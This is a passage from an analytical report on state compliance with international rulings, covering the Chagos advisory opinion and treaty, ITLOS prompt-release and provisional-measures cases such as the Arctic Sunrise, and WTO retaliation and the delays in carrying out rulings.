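Islanders who relied on the opinion in the English courts lost in 2020. Mauritius did better in international organisations. In 2021 the Universal Postal Union stopped recognising stamps that Britain issued for the territory. The next year, lawyers at the UN's food agency advised that the body managing tuna fishing in the Indian Ocean should treat the islands as part of Mauritius. The stamps mattered little to Britain, but both steps made its claim to the islands look weaker.

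The most important step was a case Mauritius brought against a third country, the Maldives, which lie north of the Chagos Islands. Mauritius asked a Special Chamber of ITLOS, the law of the sea tribunal, to draw the sea boundary between the two countries. The Maldives objected that the judges could not do this without first deciding whether Britain or Mauritius owned the Chagos Islands, and that they could not decide that without Britain taking part. If the objection had succeeded, the case would have ended.

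In January 2021 the Chamber rejected it. The judges accepted that the ICJ's opinion was not binding, but held that its findings were "authoritative" and had "legal effect". In their view the ICJ had in substance settled the question of sovereignty, so they could treat Mauritius as the coastal state even though Britain still governed the islands. In 2023 they drew the boundary.

Sthoeger notes that the ruling attracted criticism for the legal conclusions the tribunal drew from the opinion. The objection is serious because Britain never agreed to have a court decide who owned the islands and the ICJ gave only advice, yet the tribunal decided a case as if that advice had settled the matter. The ruling binds only Mauritius and the Maldives, so Britain did not have to do anything. But it showed how a tribunal was likely to see Britain's claim if the question came up again.

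In November 2022 Britain announced negotiations with Mauritius over the exercise of sovereignty over the Chagos Islands. A Conservative government held eleven rounds of talks, and its Labour successor completed the negotiations. The two countries signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. Mauritius would get sovereignty over all the islands, including Diego Garcia. Britain would keep the right to run the base there for 99 years, at a cost of at least £120 million a year.

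### Why the treaty is not in force

Britain had to change its domestic law before it could ratify the treaty. The House of Commons Library's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill 2024-25* (2025) explains that the bill would end British sovereignty over the islands but let Britain keep administering Diego Garcia. The bill passed the Commons in October 2025 and returned from the House of Lords with amendments in January 2026, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill*.

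That month President Donald Trump, whose administration had welcomed the treaty, called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the reversal to two disputes between the United States and Britain that had nothing to do with the ICJ or Mauritius, one over Trump's wish to acquire Greenland and the other over Britain's refusal to let American forces use the island for offensive operations against Iran.

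Trump's opposition mattered because Britain and the United States had to update their 1966 agreement on the base before Britain could ratify. Officials had already agreed the new text, the minister Stephen Doughty told the Commons in April (Parallel Parliament, *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill Debate*, 2026), but the United States would not sign it. The bill ran out of time when the parliamentary session ended. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that the government was reviewing the deal and could not go ahead without American support.

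Mauritius has kept pressing Britain over Chagos. Prime ministers Navin Ramgoolam of Mauritius and Andy Burnham of Britain agreed at a Commonwealth summit in early November to draw up a joint plan by December, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026). Later that month Ramgoolam told parliament that Mauritius might otherwise turn to other options under international law, as Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* reports. He also reminded Britain that a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratification. Britain therefore has one new legal duty over Chagos, which comes from signing the treaty rather than from the advisory opinion.

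As of December 2026 the treaty is not in force and Britain still administers the islands.

### How much did the opinion contribute?

Sthoeger, who has worked for Britain on the Chagos dispute, wrote in 2023 that the opinion had already influenced both governments' decisions. LSJ's *The impact of the ICJ's advisory opinions in international disputes* also uses Chagos to argue that opinions can help settle disputes. The timing fits this view, since Britain had refused for decades to negotiate over sovereignty and agreed to do so after losing at the ICJ, in the Assembly and in effect at ITLOS. The announcement of talks also mentioned "relevant legal proceedings".

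British ministers have instead cited the security of the base as their reason. Doughty's statement in April 2026 was mostly about military capabilities and the alliance with the United States. He expressed regret for the removal of the islanders but did not say that Britain owed Mauritius the islands.

These explanations are more compatible than they first seem. Ministers said the base was at risk because its legal position was uncertain, and much of that uncertainty came from the opinion. John Healey, the defence secretary when Britain signed, told Parliament that the most pressing danger was a case at the law of the sea tribunal. The British government seems to have worried more about a binding ruling that might follow from the opinion than about the opinion itself.

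Opponents of the treaty thought the government was exaggerating, and they had a point. Britain has opted out of compulsory law of the sea procedures for disputes about military activities, so a tribunal might well have found no jurisdiction over the base. Even a binding ruling would not have closed the base. The practical risk was probably to things the base needs from others, such as supplies and communications, and it's hard to say how large that risk was.

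Britain also had diplomatic reasons. Only five states voted with it in 2019, and most of its European allies abstained. By late 2022 Britain was also asking African and Asian governments to condemn Russia for taking Ukrainian territory, and Chagos made that request awkward. Mauritius based much of this pressure on the opinion, so it's difficult to count diplomacy as a separate cause.

Britain probably would not have signed this treaty without the opinion, but I would not give the opinion most of the credit. Britain signed only because Mauritius let it keep the base and Washington approved. When Washington withdrew its approval, the opinion was not enough to carry the treaty through.

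Even if the treaty is ratified, states could also still dispute whether Britain had followed the opinion. The judges wanted Britain to end its administration of the islands, and the treaty would let it run the largest island for another 99 years. But Mauritius has agreed to that, and a sovereign state can lease out its territory. Some islanders support the treaty as their best chance of resettlement, while others reject a deal that two governments made without them.

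### Namibia and other older opinions

Namibia shows how long an advisory opinion can take to produce a result. South Africa had governed the territory since the First World War and refused to give it up after the UN ended its mandate in 1966. Ethiopia and Liberia had sought a binding ruling from the ICJ, but the judges dismissed their case that year without ruling on South Africa's conduct. In 1970 the Security Council asked for an advisory opinion, the only time it has done so.

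In 1971 the ICJ advised that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal, that it must withdraw immediately and that other states must not support its rule. The Security Council agreed, but South Africa stayed. Sthoeger notes that Britain, sometimes joined by France and the United States, kept vetoing draft resolutions on Namibia.

Namibia became independent in 1990, nineteen years after the opinion. South Africa agreed to leave after a long war against Namibian guerrillas and Cuban troops in Angola, as part of a deal under which the Cubans left too. The opinion helped keep other states from recognising South African rule, but the war and its cost explain the date of the withdrawal much better.

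Other opinions have had mixed results.

| Opinion | The judges' answer | What governments did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admission to the UN (1948) | Members may apply only the Charter's criteria when they vote on applicants | Some kept using admission as a political tool |
| Injuries to UN staff (1949) | The UN can claim compensation from a state | Israel paid for the murder of the mediator Folke Bernadotte |
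| Peacekeeping costs (1962) | The costs of missions in Egypt and the Congo are UN expenses, which members share | France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay, and kept their votes |
| Western Sahara (1975) | Morocco's historical ties did not amount to sovereignty | Morocco sent in 350,000 marchers three weeks later and took most of the territory |
| Kosovo (2010) | Its declaration of independence did not break international law | No state had to do anything |

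Israel's payment is the clearest case of a state acting on an advisory opinion. The UN asked for $54,628, and Israel paid it in 1950. But the sum was small, and Israel had been a UN member for only a year.

Researchers have mostly left advisory opinions out of their counts of compliance, as Jones did. Mitchell and Hensel's count of boundary rulings included three, but these were interwar opinions about borders and are weak evidence about other advisory opinions. The cases in the table can't be used to estimate a compliance rate either, because they are among the best known and so probably among the most contested.

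A proper count would be difficult because someone would have to decide how to classify opinions that required nothing, like the one on Kosovo, and those that describe duties of every state.

### The climate opinion in national courts

Vanuatu led the campaign for the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change, which the judges adopted unanimously in July 2025. The court advised that states have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. A state that breaches this duty may have to stop the breach, promise not to repeat it and make full reparation.

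In May 2026 the UN General Assembly welcomed the ICJ's climate opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) lists the opponents, which included the world's three largest oil producers, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* reports that the United States had tried to get the resolution withdrawn.

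IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". An early draft would have created a register of climate damage, similar to the one for the wall, but the sponsors dropped it during negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution confirming state obligations to combat climate change* (2026). The wall register covers damage by one state, which makes it much easier for states to support than a climate register that might include damage by most of them.

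National courts have picked up the opinion faster than governments have. Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026) describes three cases:

- In September 2025 Canada's Federal Court struck out a climate claim by Indigenous leaders as too broad, but let them amend it. The court thought the opinion could influence how Canadian judges interpret domestic law.
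- In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch government had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It cited the opinion and ordered stronger measures. The government has appealed.
- In June 2026 a Paris court used the opinion to interpret a French law on companies' duty of care. It gave the oil company TotalEnergies six months to include emissions from burning its products in its plan for managing risks.

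The Dutch and French orders are binding, so an advisory opinion can lead to legal obligations through orders like these, even though it has no legal force itself. Those obligations may also apply to companies, which cannot be parties to cases at the ICJ.

But these three cases were chosen from rulings that cite the opinion, and the courts might have reached the same results without it. Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, caution that judges have so far used the recent climate opinions mainly to support reasoning already based on domestic or regional law. The Dutch case is an example, since the Netherlands' Supreme Court had already ordered the government in 2019 to make deeper emissions cuts, without any opinion from the ICJ.

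The French ruling is stronger evidence. TotalEnergies had argued that the law did not cover global warming, and the judges relied heavily on the opinion in deciding that it did. But they also cited other courts, so they might have reached the same conclusion without the opinion.

The effect of an advisory opinion also depends on domestic law. In February 2026 a Brazilian judge ordered a man who had illegally cleared nearly 145 hectares of the Amazon to restore the forest and pay about $423,000 for climate damage. The judge cited the ICJ's opinion and a similar one from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Setzer and Higham class this as binding use, because countries that have joined the American Convention on Human Rights must align their decisions with the Inter-American Court's. No such rule exists for the ICJ's opinions.

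Governments' climate policies show little sign of the opinion's influence so far. The United States has since revoked the scientific finding on which its federal limits on greenhouse gases rested. China, the largest emitter, voted for the Assembly's resolution, but such a vote requires little of a government. The resolution asks the UN Secretary-General to report on "ways to advance compliance" with the Court's findings, so the Assembly describes acting on them as compliance even though the opinion is not binding.

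## Do states obey the law of the sea tribunals?

States carry out most rulings of the law of the sea tribunals, although nobody can enforce them. Phan (2019) found that states had implemented the overwhelming majority of decisions under UNCLOS, and that permanent members of the Security Council had complied even after losing cases brought against them without their consent. China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea award is the best-known exception.

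This fits poorly with the idea that states obey mainly because of sanctions. But many of these rulings require very little, such as releasing a fishing boat in exchange for a bond or consulting a neighbour about a building project. When the tribunal ordered Russia to return ships it had seized in political confrontations, Russia took months to return them and denied that it was complying with the order.

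### How prompt release works

A coastal state that catches a foreign boat fishing illegally can take it to port and prosecute the captain. The trial may take months, during which the owner earns nothing and the crew may be stuck on board. Prompt release lets the ship and crew leave before the trial ends, in exchange for a reasonable bond.

The flag state can let someone else apply on its behalf, and the shipowner's lawyers have often run the case with its written permission. If the two states don't agree on a court within ten days of the detention, the flag state can go to ITLOS. The tribunal's rules call for a hearing within 15 days of the application and a judgment within 14 days of the end of the hearing, so the case takes about a month.

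The procedure covers only detentions for which UNCLOS requires release on bond, mostly those for fishing and pollution offences. That limit was the main issue in the tribunal's first case. In October 1997 Guinea arrested the Saiga, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea called this smuggling, which the procedure does not cover. According to ITLOS's *Digest of Jurisprudence* (2016), the judges held by 12 votes to nine that they could treat the arrest as a fishing matter, because a state may arguably regulate the refuelling of fishing boats as part of managing its fish. They also rejected Guinea's objection that nobody had offered a bond, because a flag state can apply without posting one first.

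A bond must be reasonable in amount, nature and form. In later cases the judges considered the seriousness of the alleged offence, the possible penalties, the value of the ship and cargo, and what the detaining state had asked for. They have no formula for weighing these factors, but they have usually set a lower figure than the detaining state wanted. France wanted 20 million francs for the Camouco and 56.4 million for the Monte Confurco, both accused of poaching toothfish in its southern waters. The judges set 8 million and 18 million, and half of the second sum was the value of fish France had already seized. Australia wanted an extra A$1 million to guarantee the future good behaviour of the Volga. The judges refused because a bond secures only the case at hand.

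The judges don't decide whether the captain broke the law, so the coastal state can continue its prosecution, and it can take any fine out of the bond. The state therefore gives up little by obeying, because it receives cash or a bank guarantee in exchange for a ship that it would otherwise have to guard and maintain.

### What happened to the ships

ITLOS ordered a release in six cases between 1997 and 2007.

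| Ship | Respondent | Bond | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saiga (1997) | Guinea | $400,000, plus the fuel Guinea had unloaded | Released 80 days after the bond |
| Camouco (2000) | France | 8 million francs | Released |
| Monte Confurco (2000) | France | 18 million francs | No reported refusal |
| Volga (2002) | Australia | A$1.92 million | Bond never posted, ship forfeited |
| Juno Trader (2004) | Guinea-Bissau | €300,000 | No reported refusal |
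| Hoshinmaru (2007) | Russia | 10 million roubles | Released the same month |

None of the six respondents openly refused to comply, though Guinea came closest. After the owner's bank guarantee arrived on 10 December 1997, Guinea objected to its wording and kept the tanker Saiga. In January 1998 the flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, asked the tribunal to order Guinea to comply with the first judgment. Guinea released the ship on 28 February, before the tribunal ruled on that request. In 1999 the judges said that releasing the ship 80 days after the guarantee arrived was not prompt, but that Guinea was not responsible for all of the delay.

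The Volga shouldn't count as compliance or noncompliance, because Australia had no duty to release the ship until the owner posted the bond, and the owner never did. Counting the two entries with no reported refusal as compliance requires assuming, as Paulson did for ICJ judgments, that silence means compliance. The assumption is safer here, because an owner who has posted a bond and not got the ship back has a strong reason to complain.

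Excluding the Volga, respondents released the ship in all five cases, as far as anyone has reported, though one did so very late. That is an excellent record, but a state can avoid an order by acting before the judges rule, and a count of disobeyed orders omits such cases. Japan sued Russia over two fishing boats in July 2007. Russia's Supreme Court confirmed the confiscation of one of them, the Tomimaru, eleven days before the tribunal ruled, and the judges found that there was nothing left to release. In 2022 the Marshall Islands applied for the release of a tanker, the Heroic Idun, from Equatorial Guinea, which handed the ship to Nigeria within days. The Marshall Islands then withdrew the case.

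Two other applications ended less suspiciously. Yemen released a Panamanian ship in 2001 before the tribunal ruled, and Belize failed to prove that it was the flag state of a trawler held by France.

Releasing a ship also doesn't mean that it will stop poaching. In 2002 France caught the former Camouco again, under a new name.

### Interim orders from Hamburg

ITLOS has ordered provisional measures in disputes over subjects as different as tuna quotas and a nuclear fuel plant. If a case is going to arbitration, ITLOS can order measures only if it finds that the arbitrators would appear to have jurisdiction and that the matter is too urgent to wait for them.

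| Case | What the judges ordered | What happened | Obeyed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southern Bluefin Tuna (1999) | Japan, Australia and New Zealand must keep to their agreed quotas | Japan stopped its extra "experimental" fishing, but its fleet probably exceeded the quota | Doubtful |
| MOX Plant (2001) | Ireland and Britain must consult and share information about a nuclear fuel plant | They did, and Britain opened the plant | Yes |
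| Land Reclamation (2003) | Malaysia and Singapore must set up a joint expert study; Singapore must avoid irreparable harm | The experts reported in 2004 and the two states settled in 2005 | Yes |
| ARA Libertad (2012) | Ghana must release an Argentine naval ship | Ghana released it four days later | Yes |
| Arctic Sunrise (2013) | Russia must release a Greenpeace ship and 30 people | The people left within weeks, the ship after eight months | Late |
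| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire (2015) | Ghana must not start new oil drilling in disputed waters | The judges found in 2017 that Ghana had complied | Yes |
| Enrica Lexie (2015) | Italy and India must suspend court cases over two Italian marines | India's Supreme Court suspended its proceedings two days later | Yes |
| Ukrainian naval vessels (2019) | Russia must release three ships and 24 servicemen | The men went home after 105 days, the ships after 177 | Late |
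| San Padre Pio (2019) | Nigeria must release a Swiss-flagged tanker and its crew against a $14 million bond | The tanker left in December 2021, after a settlement | Late at best |

States obeyed promptly in five of these nine cases (56%), which is close to the usual estimate for the ICJ's provisional measures since LaGrand. If late compliance counts, the rate is 89%. The law of the sea orders may therefore have a better reputation partly because researchers count late compliance, and partly because the tribunal has not had to order a state to end a war.

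The MOX Plant order shows how little some of these orders require. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and wanted the judges to stop Britain from starting up the plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The judges saw no urgent need for that and told both governments to cooperate instead. Britain opened the plant later that month without breaching the order. Singapore also kept reclaiming land during the expert study, but it changed some of its plans in the settlement. The order in that case therefore probably helped Malaysia more than the MOX Plant order helped Ireland.

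Japan very likely broke the tuna order while it was in force, if a later review of its catches was right. It did halt the experimental programme that Australia and New Zealand had complained about, and it won the case in 2000, when the arbitrators found that they had no jurisdiction and revoked the order. But in 2006 an independent review for the tuna commission concluded that Japan had probably caught far more than its quota for about two decades. Japan disputed the scale but accepted a much smaller quota. Until the review, the order had looked like a success, so an assessment made in 2001 would have missed any breach.

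Ghana released the ARA Libertad quickly in large part because its own government already wanted to. A court in Accra had detained the ship for an American hedge fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds, although the foreign ministry had told the court that a warship was immune. The tribunal's order gave the ministry a legal reason to release the ship. India was less willing, since the marines were accused of shooting two Indian fishermen, but the order it received was partly in its favor, because the judges refused to send the marines home and told Italy to suspend its own proceedings as well. In 2016 the arbitrators went further and told the two states to cooperate in letting the second marine return to Italy, and India's Supreme Court let him leave within a month.

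In July 2026 the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber issued further orders, but to the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, rather than to a state. They therefore provide no evidence yet of whether governments comply.

### The Arctic Sunrise

On 18 September 2013, Greenpeace used its Dutch-flagged icebreaker, the Arctic Sunrise, to protest at the Prirazlomnaya, a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Five inflatable boats approached the platform and two campaigners began to climb it. Water cannon and the Russian coast guard forced them down. The icebreaker did not stop despite repeated orders, and the next evening Russian forces boarded it from a helicopter and towed it to Murmansk. Russia jailed all 30 people on board, from 19 countries, and charged them with piracy, later reducing the charge to hooliganism.

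The Netherlands could not use the prompt release procedure because Russia was not holding the ship for a fishing or pollution offence. The Netherlands started arbitration on 4 October and asked ITLOS for provisional measures on 21 October. Russia told the tribunal the next day that it would not take part.

Russia's only legal reason was that, when it joined UNCLOS, it had opted out of binding procedures for disputes about law enforcement. *The Russian Federation and the Arctic Sunrise Case* (Oude Elferink, 2016) explains that UNCLOS allows this opt-out only for enforcement connected with fisheries and marine research. In its note, Russia quoted the broad wording of its declaration but left out that it had made the declaration under the article containing this limit. The objection was weak, and both ITLOS and the arbitrators rejected it.

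On 22 November 2013 the judges voted 19 to two to order Russia to release the ship and everyone detained, and to let them leave the country, as soon as the Netherlands posted a bank guarantee of €3.6 million. The judges from Russia and Ukraine dissented. Both governments had to report on their compliance by 2 December, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Orders the Release of the Arctic Sunrise and the Detained Persons* (2013). The Netherlands posted the guarantee on that date.

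By the day of the order, Russian courts had granted bail to 29 of the 30 detainees and 26 were out of jail, NL Times (2013) reported. The last, an Australian, got out within a week. But the detainees could not leave Russia until parliament passed an amnesty on 18 December to mark the 20th anniversary of the constitution. The foreigners were free to go by 29 December. Russia kept the ship under arrest until 6 June 2014, and it sailed from Murmansk on 1 August, 242 days after the Netherlands posted the guarantee.

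The arbitrators confirmed their jurisdiction in November 2014 and ruled on the merits in August 2015, again without Russia. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Arbitral Tribunal Renders Award on the Merits* (2015) summarises why they found the seizure illegal. Piracy could not justify it, because piracy requires an attack on another ship and an oil platform is not a ship. A coastal state can pursue a foreign ship from the safety zone around a platform and arrest it further out, but only if the pursuit is uninterrupted, and the arbitrators found that Russia's was interrupted. They also held that Russia had breached the ITLOS order by taking too long to release the ship and to let it and the crew leave the country. Oude Elferink thinks Russia's absence may have significantly affected the outcome, because the arbitrators had to establish the facts without Russia's account.

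In July 2017 the arbitrators awarded the Netherlands €5,395,561.61 plus interest, according to Greenpeace. Russia refused to pay. Raam op Rusland's *Russian-Dutch settlement on Arctic Sunrise is a recognition of international law* describes quiet talks between officials in 2018 and 2019. After those talks, the two foreign ministers announced a full and final settlement on 17 May 2019. The terms are confidential, but Rappler reported that Russia was expected to pay €2.7 million, half the damages and no interest.

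### Defiance, late compliance or coincidence?

Russia maintained that it had released the ship and crew under its national laws and that the match with the order was a coincidence, according to IISTL's *Compensation for the unlawful arrest and detention of the Arctic Sunrise*.

This is at least partly true for the crew. Most of them had bail before the judges ruled, so the order can't have caused their bail, but the court case might have, since the hearing was on 6 November and everyone knew a ruling was coming. The amnesty also freed many people who had nothing to do with Greenpeace, including two members of the punk band Pussy Riot, and Russia had an obvious reason to look merciful before hosting the Winter Olympics in February 2014.

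However, Oude Elferink (2019), in *Settlement of the Dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise*, notes that legislators amended the amnesty bill at the last moment to include the charges against the Greenpeace crew. Someone in Moscow therefore wanted to end this particular case. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was the tribunal's order, the Olympics or two months of bad press.

The ship's release is more informative than the crew's. The guarantee covered both, so a government quietly carrying out the order would have released them at the same time. Russia let the crew go in December but kept the ship for another six months. The Olympics can't explain why it gave up the ship in June, when the Games were over and the annexation of Crimea had ruined its relations with the West. The pending arbitration may have influenced the decision, since the damages for loss of use were growing, but so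 may the fact that Russian investigators were about to close the criminal case.

| What Russia had to do | What it did | Likely grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release the crew and let them leave | They left within four weeks of the guarantee | Slightly late, probably for other reasons |
| Release the ship | It sailed after eight months | Late |
| Report to ITLOS | No sign of a Russian report | None |
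| Pay its share of the arbitrators' costs | It paid nothing during the case | None |
| Pay €5.4 million plus interest | It reportedly agreed to pay €2.7 million | Partial and late |

Russia seems to have defied the tribunals but later done most of what they ordered. It never accepted their jurisdiction, and the settlement left both sides' legal positions unchanged. But it did release the ship and the prisoners, and it apparently paid a few million euros.

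The award on the merits very probably influenced the settlement. In the joint statement that came with it, Russia agreed that a coastal state "should tolerate some level of nuisance" from protests at sea and that its response must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Oude Elferink shows that the statement takes these words from the award, which Russia had rejected. Unlike the award, the statement doesn't tie protest to the freedom of navigation, and it has more about the duties of flag states, which Russia had accused the Netherlands of neglecting. Greenpeace nevertheless welcomed the statement, in *Settlement of the Arctic Sunrise case between the Netherlands and Russia*, as confirming the substance of the ruling.

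Russia had behaved very differently in the Hoshinmaru case in 2007. It appeared, argued about the size of the bond, lost, and released the boat within days of the owner's payment. The two orders were nearly identical in form, since both required Russia to free a foreign ship in exchange for a guarantee. But the Hoshinmaru case was a routine dispute over a Japanese salmon boat accused of misreporting its catch, while the Arctic Sunrise had challenged Russia's plans for Arctic oil and drawn media coverage around the world.

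### Three Ukrainian ships and a prisoner swap

In November 2018 the Russian coast guard fired on and captured three small Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, between the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. Russia charged the 24 men on board with crossing its border illegally. Ukraine began arbitration and also applied to ITLOS. On 25 May 2019 the judges voted 19 to one to order Russia to release the ships and the men immediately. Unlike in the Arctic Sunrise case, they did not require a bond, because warships are immune from arrest.

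Russia sent a memorandum but did not attend the hearing. In June it offered to consider a release if Ukraine guaranteed that the sailors would remain available to Russian prosecutors, but Ukraine refused to give that guarantee.

The men came home on 7 September in an exchange of 35 prisoners from each side. Ukraine made a major concession by handing over Volodymyr Tsemakh, a former separatist air-defence commander whom Dutch prosecutors wanted to question about the shooting down of flight MH17, in which 298 people had died. Russia returned the ships on 18 November, three weeks before a summit in Paris on the war in eastern Ukraine, and said that its investigators no longer needed them as evidence. Ukraine's navy complained that the Russians had removed even the lamps, power sockets and toilets, which Russia denied.

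Judged only by its conduct, Russia complied with most of the order, but late. However, the judges had told it to release the men without conditions, and it released them in exchange for prisoners. Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had made bringing captives home a priority and was negotiating with Vladimir Putin about much more than the sailors. The swap also included the filmmaker Oleh Sentsov and other prisoners whom the order did not cover. That suggests the negotiations would eventually have freed the sailors without the order, although it may have helped Ukraine insist on including all 24.

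In both Russian cases, Russia let the people go home before it released the ships, and it justified the releases under its own law. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that Russia was willing to do what the tribunal ordered once it could present its actions as something other than compliance.

### When is a seizure a military activity?

Britain, China, France and Russia have opted out of compulsory UNCLOS procedures for disputes about military activities, and the United States has never joined the convention. A tribunal can therefore seldom rule on what the navies of the major powers do.

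The exception for military activities could have ended Ukraine's case at the start. Russia's coast guard had shot at Ukrainian naval ships and captured them. Russia argued in its memorandum that this was military, but it had also put the sailors on trial for an ordinary border offence. The judges looked at what the two sides had been doing and did not treat the type of ship as decisive. They thought the incident looked more like law enforcement, because the Ukrainian ships had wanted to pass through the strait, Russia had stopped them by citing a temporary closure of its waters, and it had used force to arrest them after they gave up and turned back.

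The arbitrators partly disagreed in 2022. They held that the confrontation on 25 November 2018 was a military activity, at least up to a point they would fix later, but that the detention afterwards was not. The ITLOS order dealt with the detention, so its basis mostly survived.

A state that calls a seizure law enforcement can prosecute the crew, but it may have to answer to a tribunal. It can escape the tribunal by calling the seizure military, but prosecuting the sailors for illegal entry then makes less sense. Russia prosecuted the crew and still told the tribunal that the seizure was military, and the judges held it to the label it had used at home. A more careful government could call a seizure military from the start, and the tribunal would then have no jurisdiction over many of the incidents where an order would matter most.

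### Reports that anyone can read

ITLOS requires the parties to report on how they have carried out its provisional measures, and it publishes the reports on its website. The ICJ did not begin publishing such reports regularly until 2026. In the Ukrainian case, both governments reported by the deadline of 25 June 2019. ITLOS's *Case concerning the detention of three Ukrainian naval vessels* also lists Russian notes dated 16 September, nine days after the prisoner swap, and 22 November, four days after the ships' return. The timing suggests that Russia wanted the tribunal to have a record of the releases, even though it had refused to attend the hearing.

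Publishing the reports makes a missing one easy to notice, but it can't force a government to submit one. In the Arctic Sunrise case, the judges ordered both sides to report, and ITLOS's *The "Arctic Sunrise" Case* lists only one report, presumably the Dutch one.

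## Why have the United States and the European Union left some WTO rulings unimplemented for years?

The WTO has the strongest sanctions of the systems covered here, and by the usual estimate its members comply in about four out of five disputes they lose. The United States accounts for most of the exceptions and the EU for half of the rest. Their markets are so large that few of the countries that win cases against them can hurt them much by raising tariffs. In the worst cases, a determined industry or an uninterested legislature also kept the law from being changed. Since December 2019, losing governments have had a simpler way to avoid complying, because they can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members and so cannot rule.

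### From ruling to retaliation

A small dispute over Spanish olives went through every step of the procedure. In 2018 the United States put duties on ripe olives from Spain, arguing that EU farm subsidies made them unfairly cheap. The EU complained, and in November 2021 a panel found that the duties broke WTO rules.

The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) adopted the panel's report that December, which made it binding. The losing side then has 30 days to say what it intends to do. If it can't comply immediately, it gets a "reasonable period of time", which the two sides agree on or an arbitrator sets, usually at 15 months or less. The United States had until January 2023 to comply. It revised its reasoning for the duties but kept them in place.

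If the two sides dispute whether the loser has complied, the winner can ask for a compliance panel, made up of the original panelists where possible. The EU asked for one and won again in February 2024. The winner can then ask the DSB for permission to retaliate, which it grants almost automatically. If the loser objects to the proposed amount, it can go to arbitration, where the arbitrators try to match the amount to the trade the winner is losing. They set the EU's limit at $13.64 million a year, and the DSB authorised the retaliation on 19 December 2025, according to the WTO (2025). The United States replied that the EU could retaliate only on behalf of Spain.

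By then the duties were more than seven years old, and Spain's exporters get no compensation under WTO law for the sales they had lost. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, argues that this makes delay profitable. A government keeps the benefits of an illegal measure for as long as it can stall, and a reputation for stalling may discourage other countries from suing.

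Compliance panels issued 36 reports between 1995 and 2016, and 33 found that the loser had not fully complied. Reich concludes that many losers were deliberately delaying and had no real doubt about what the rulings meant. The high success rate is not surprising, since winners presumably ask for a compliance panel only when they expect to win. It is more telling that in 21 of those 33 cases the loser still didn't comply after the second ruling, and the winner had to ask for permission to retaliate.

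An unresolved dispute stays on the DSB's agenda, and the losing party files a status report for each regular meeting. In February 2026 the United States filed addendum number 243 to its report on Section 110(5), the copyright exemption at issue in a case it lost in 2000. The EU replied, "We would like to resolve this case as soon as possible" (European Union, *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*, 2026). At the same meeting the EU presented addendum number 206 to its own report on genetically modified crops. This surveillance records who hasn't complied, but after two decades the reports have become routine and cause little embarrassment.

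### How many disputes get that far?

Reich counted 141 disputes between 1995 and 2015 in which a WTO member had broken at least one rule. In 27 of them, a winning complainant asked for permission to retaliate. Reich treats those requests as a sign of non-compliance, which gives a compliance rate of 81%.

| Who lost | Winning complainants | Requests to retaliate | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
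| United States | 75 | 26 | 35% |
| EU, Canada, Japan and other developed members | 65 | 11 | 17% |
| Developing countries, including China | 52 | 1 | 2% |
| All | 192 | 38 | 20% |

Six of the 11 requests in the second row were against the EU. By 2015, no WTO member had asked to retaliate against China, although when it joined in 2001 sceptics had expected it to be a bad member.

This measure can overstate or understate noncompliance. Some losers comply after a request, and some winners never make one, because they need the loser's goodwill or think that tariffs would hurt them more than the loser. The 2% figure for developing countries is therefore probably too low. But winners have little apparent reason to be especially quick to make requests against the United States, since a diplomatic backlash there would hurt them most. The American record is therefore very likely as bad as it looks,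 at least compared with others.

In an earlier and even more favourable count, Garrett and Smith (2002), in *The Politics of WTO Dispute Settlement*, found formal compliance in 26 of the 30 Appellate Body rulings that required it and had run their course. They warned against taking this figure at face value, because the two sides can settle on any terms after a ruling, and the WTO then treats the dispute as resolved even if the illegal measure is still in place. Governments also choose not to pursue some cases they might win. The EU dropped its complaint about the Helms-Burton Act, an American law that penalised foreign companies for doing business in Cuba, after Washington threatened to defy any ruling against it.

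Selection affects the WTO's compliance record, though less than the ICJ's, because a WTO member can't escape a complaint by refusing consent. The disputes that would produce the most open defiance may still never be filed, because another member has to be willing to bring them.

The WTO has authorised retaliation in fewer disputes than members have requested it. Froese (2024), in *Negative Reciprocity*, examined the 26 disputes in which the WTO had authorised it, about 4% of the roughly 620 complaints that members had filed by the end of 2023. Most complaints never lead to a ruling against anyone, so the share of Reich's 141 lost disputes, 18%, is more useful. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because members lost more cases after 2015. These counts also depend on how researchers group related complaints. VoxEU found retaliation requests in 28 disputes by the end of 2013, one more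 than Reich found two years later.

According to Vidigal's *Remedies and Compliance*, governments that win WTO disputes do not sue in order to retaliate, and they seldom retaliate when the WTO authorizes it.

### Industries that can block a ruling

The same two governments can settle one dispute in months and leave another open for decades, so size and power can't fully explain the delays. In a draft working paper, *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings*, Spilker (2012) looked for an explanation in the differences between disputes. The paper covers 96 rulings in complaints filed up to 2006 and measures the time until the winner officially acknowledged that the loser had complied.

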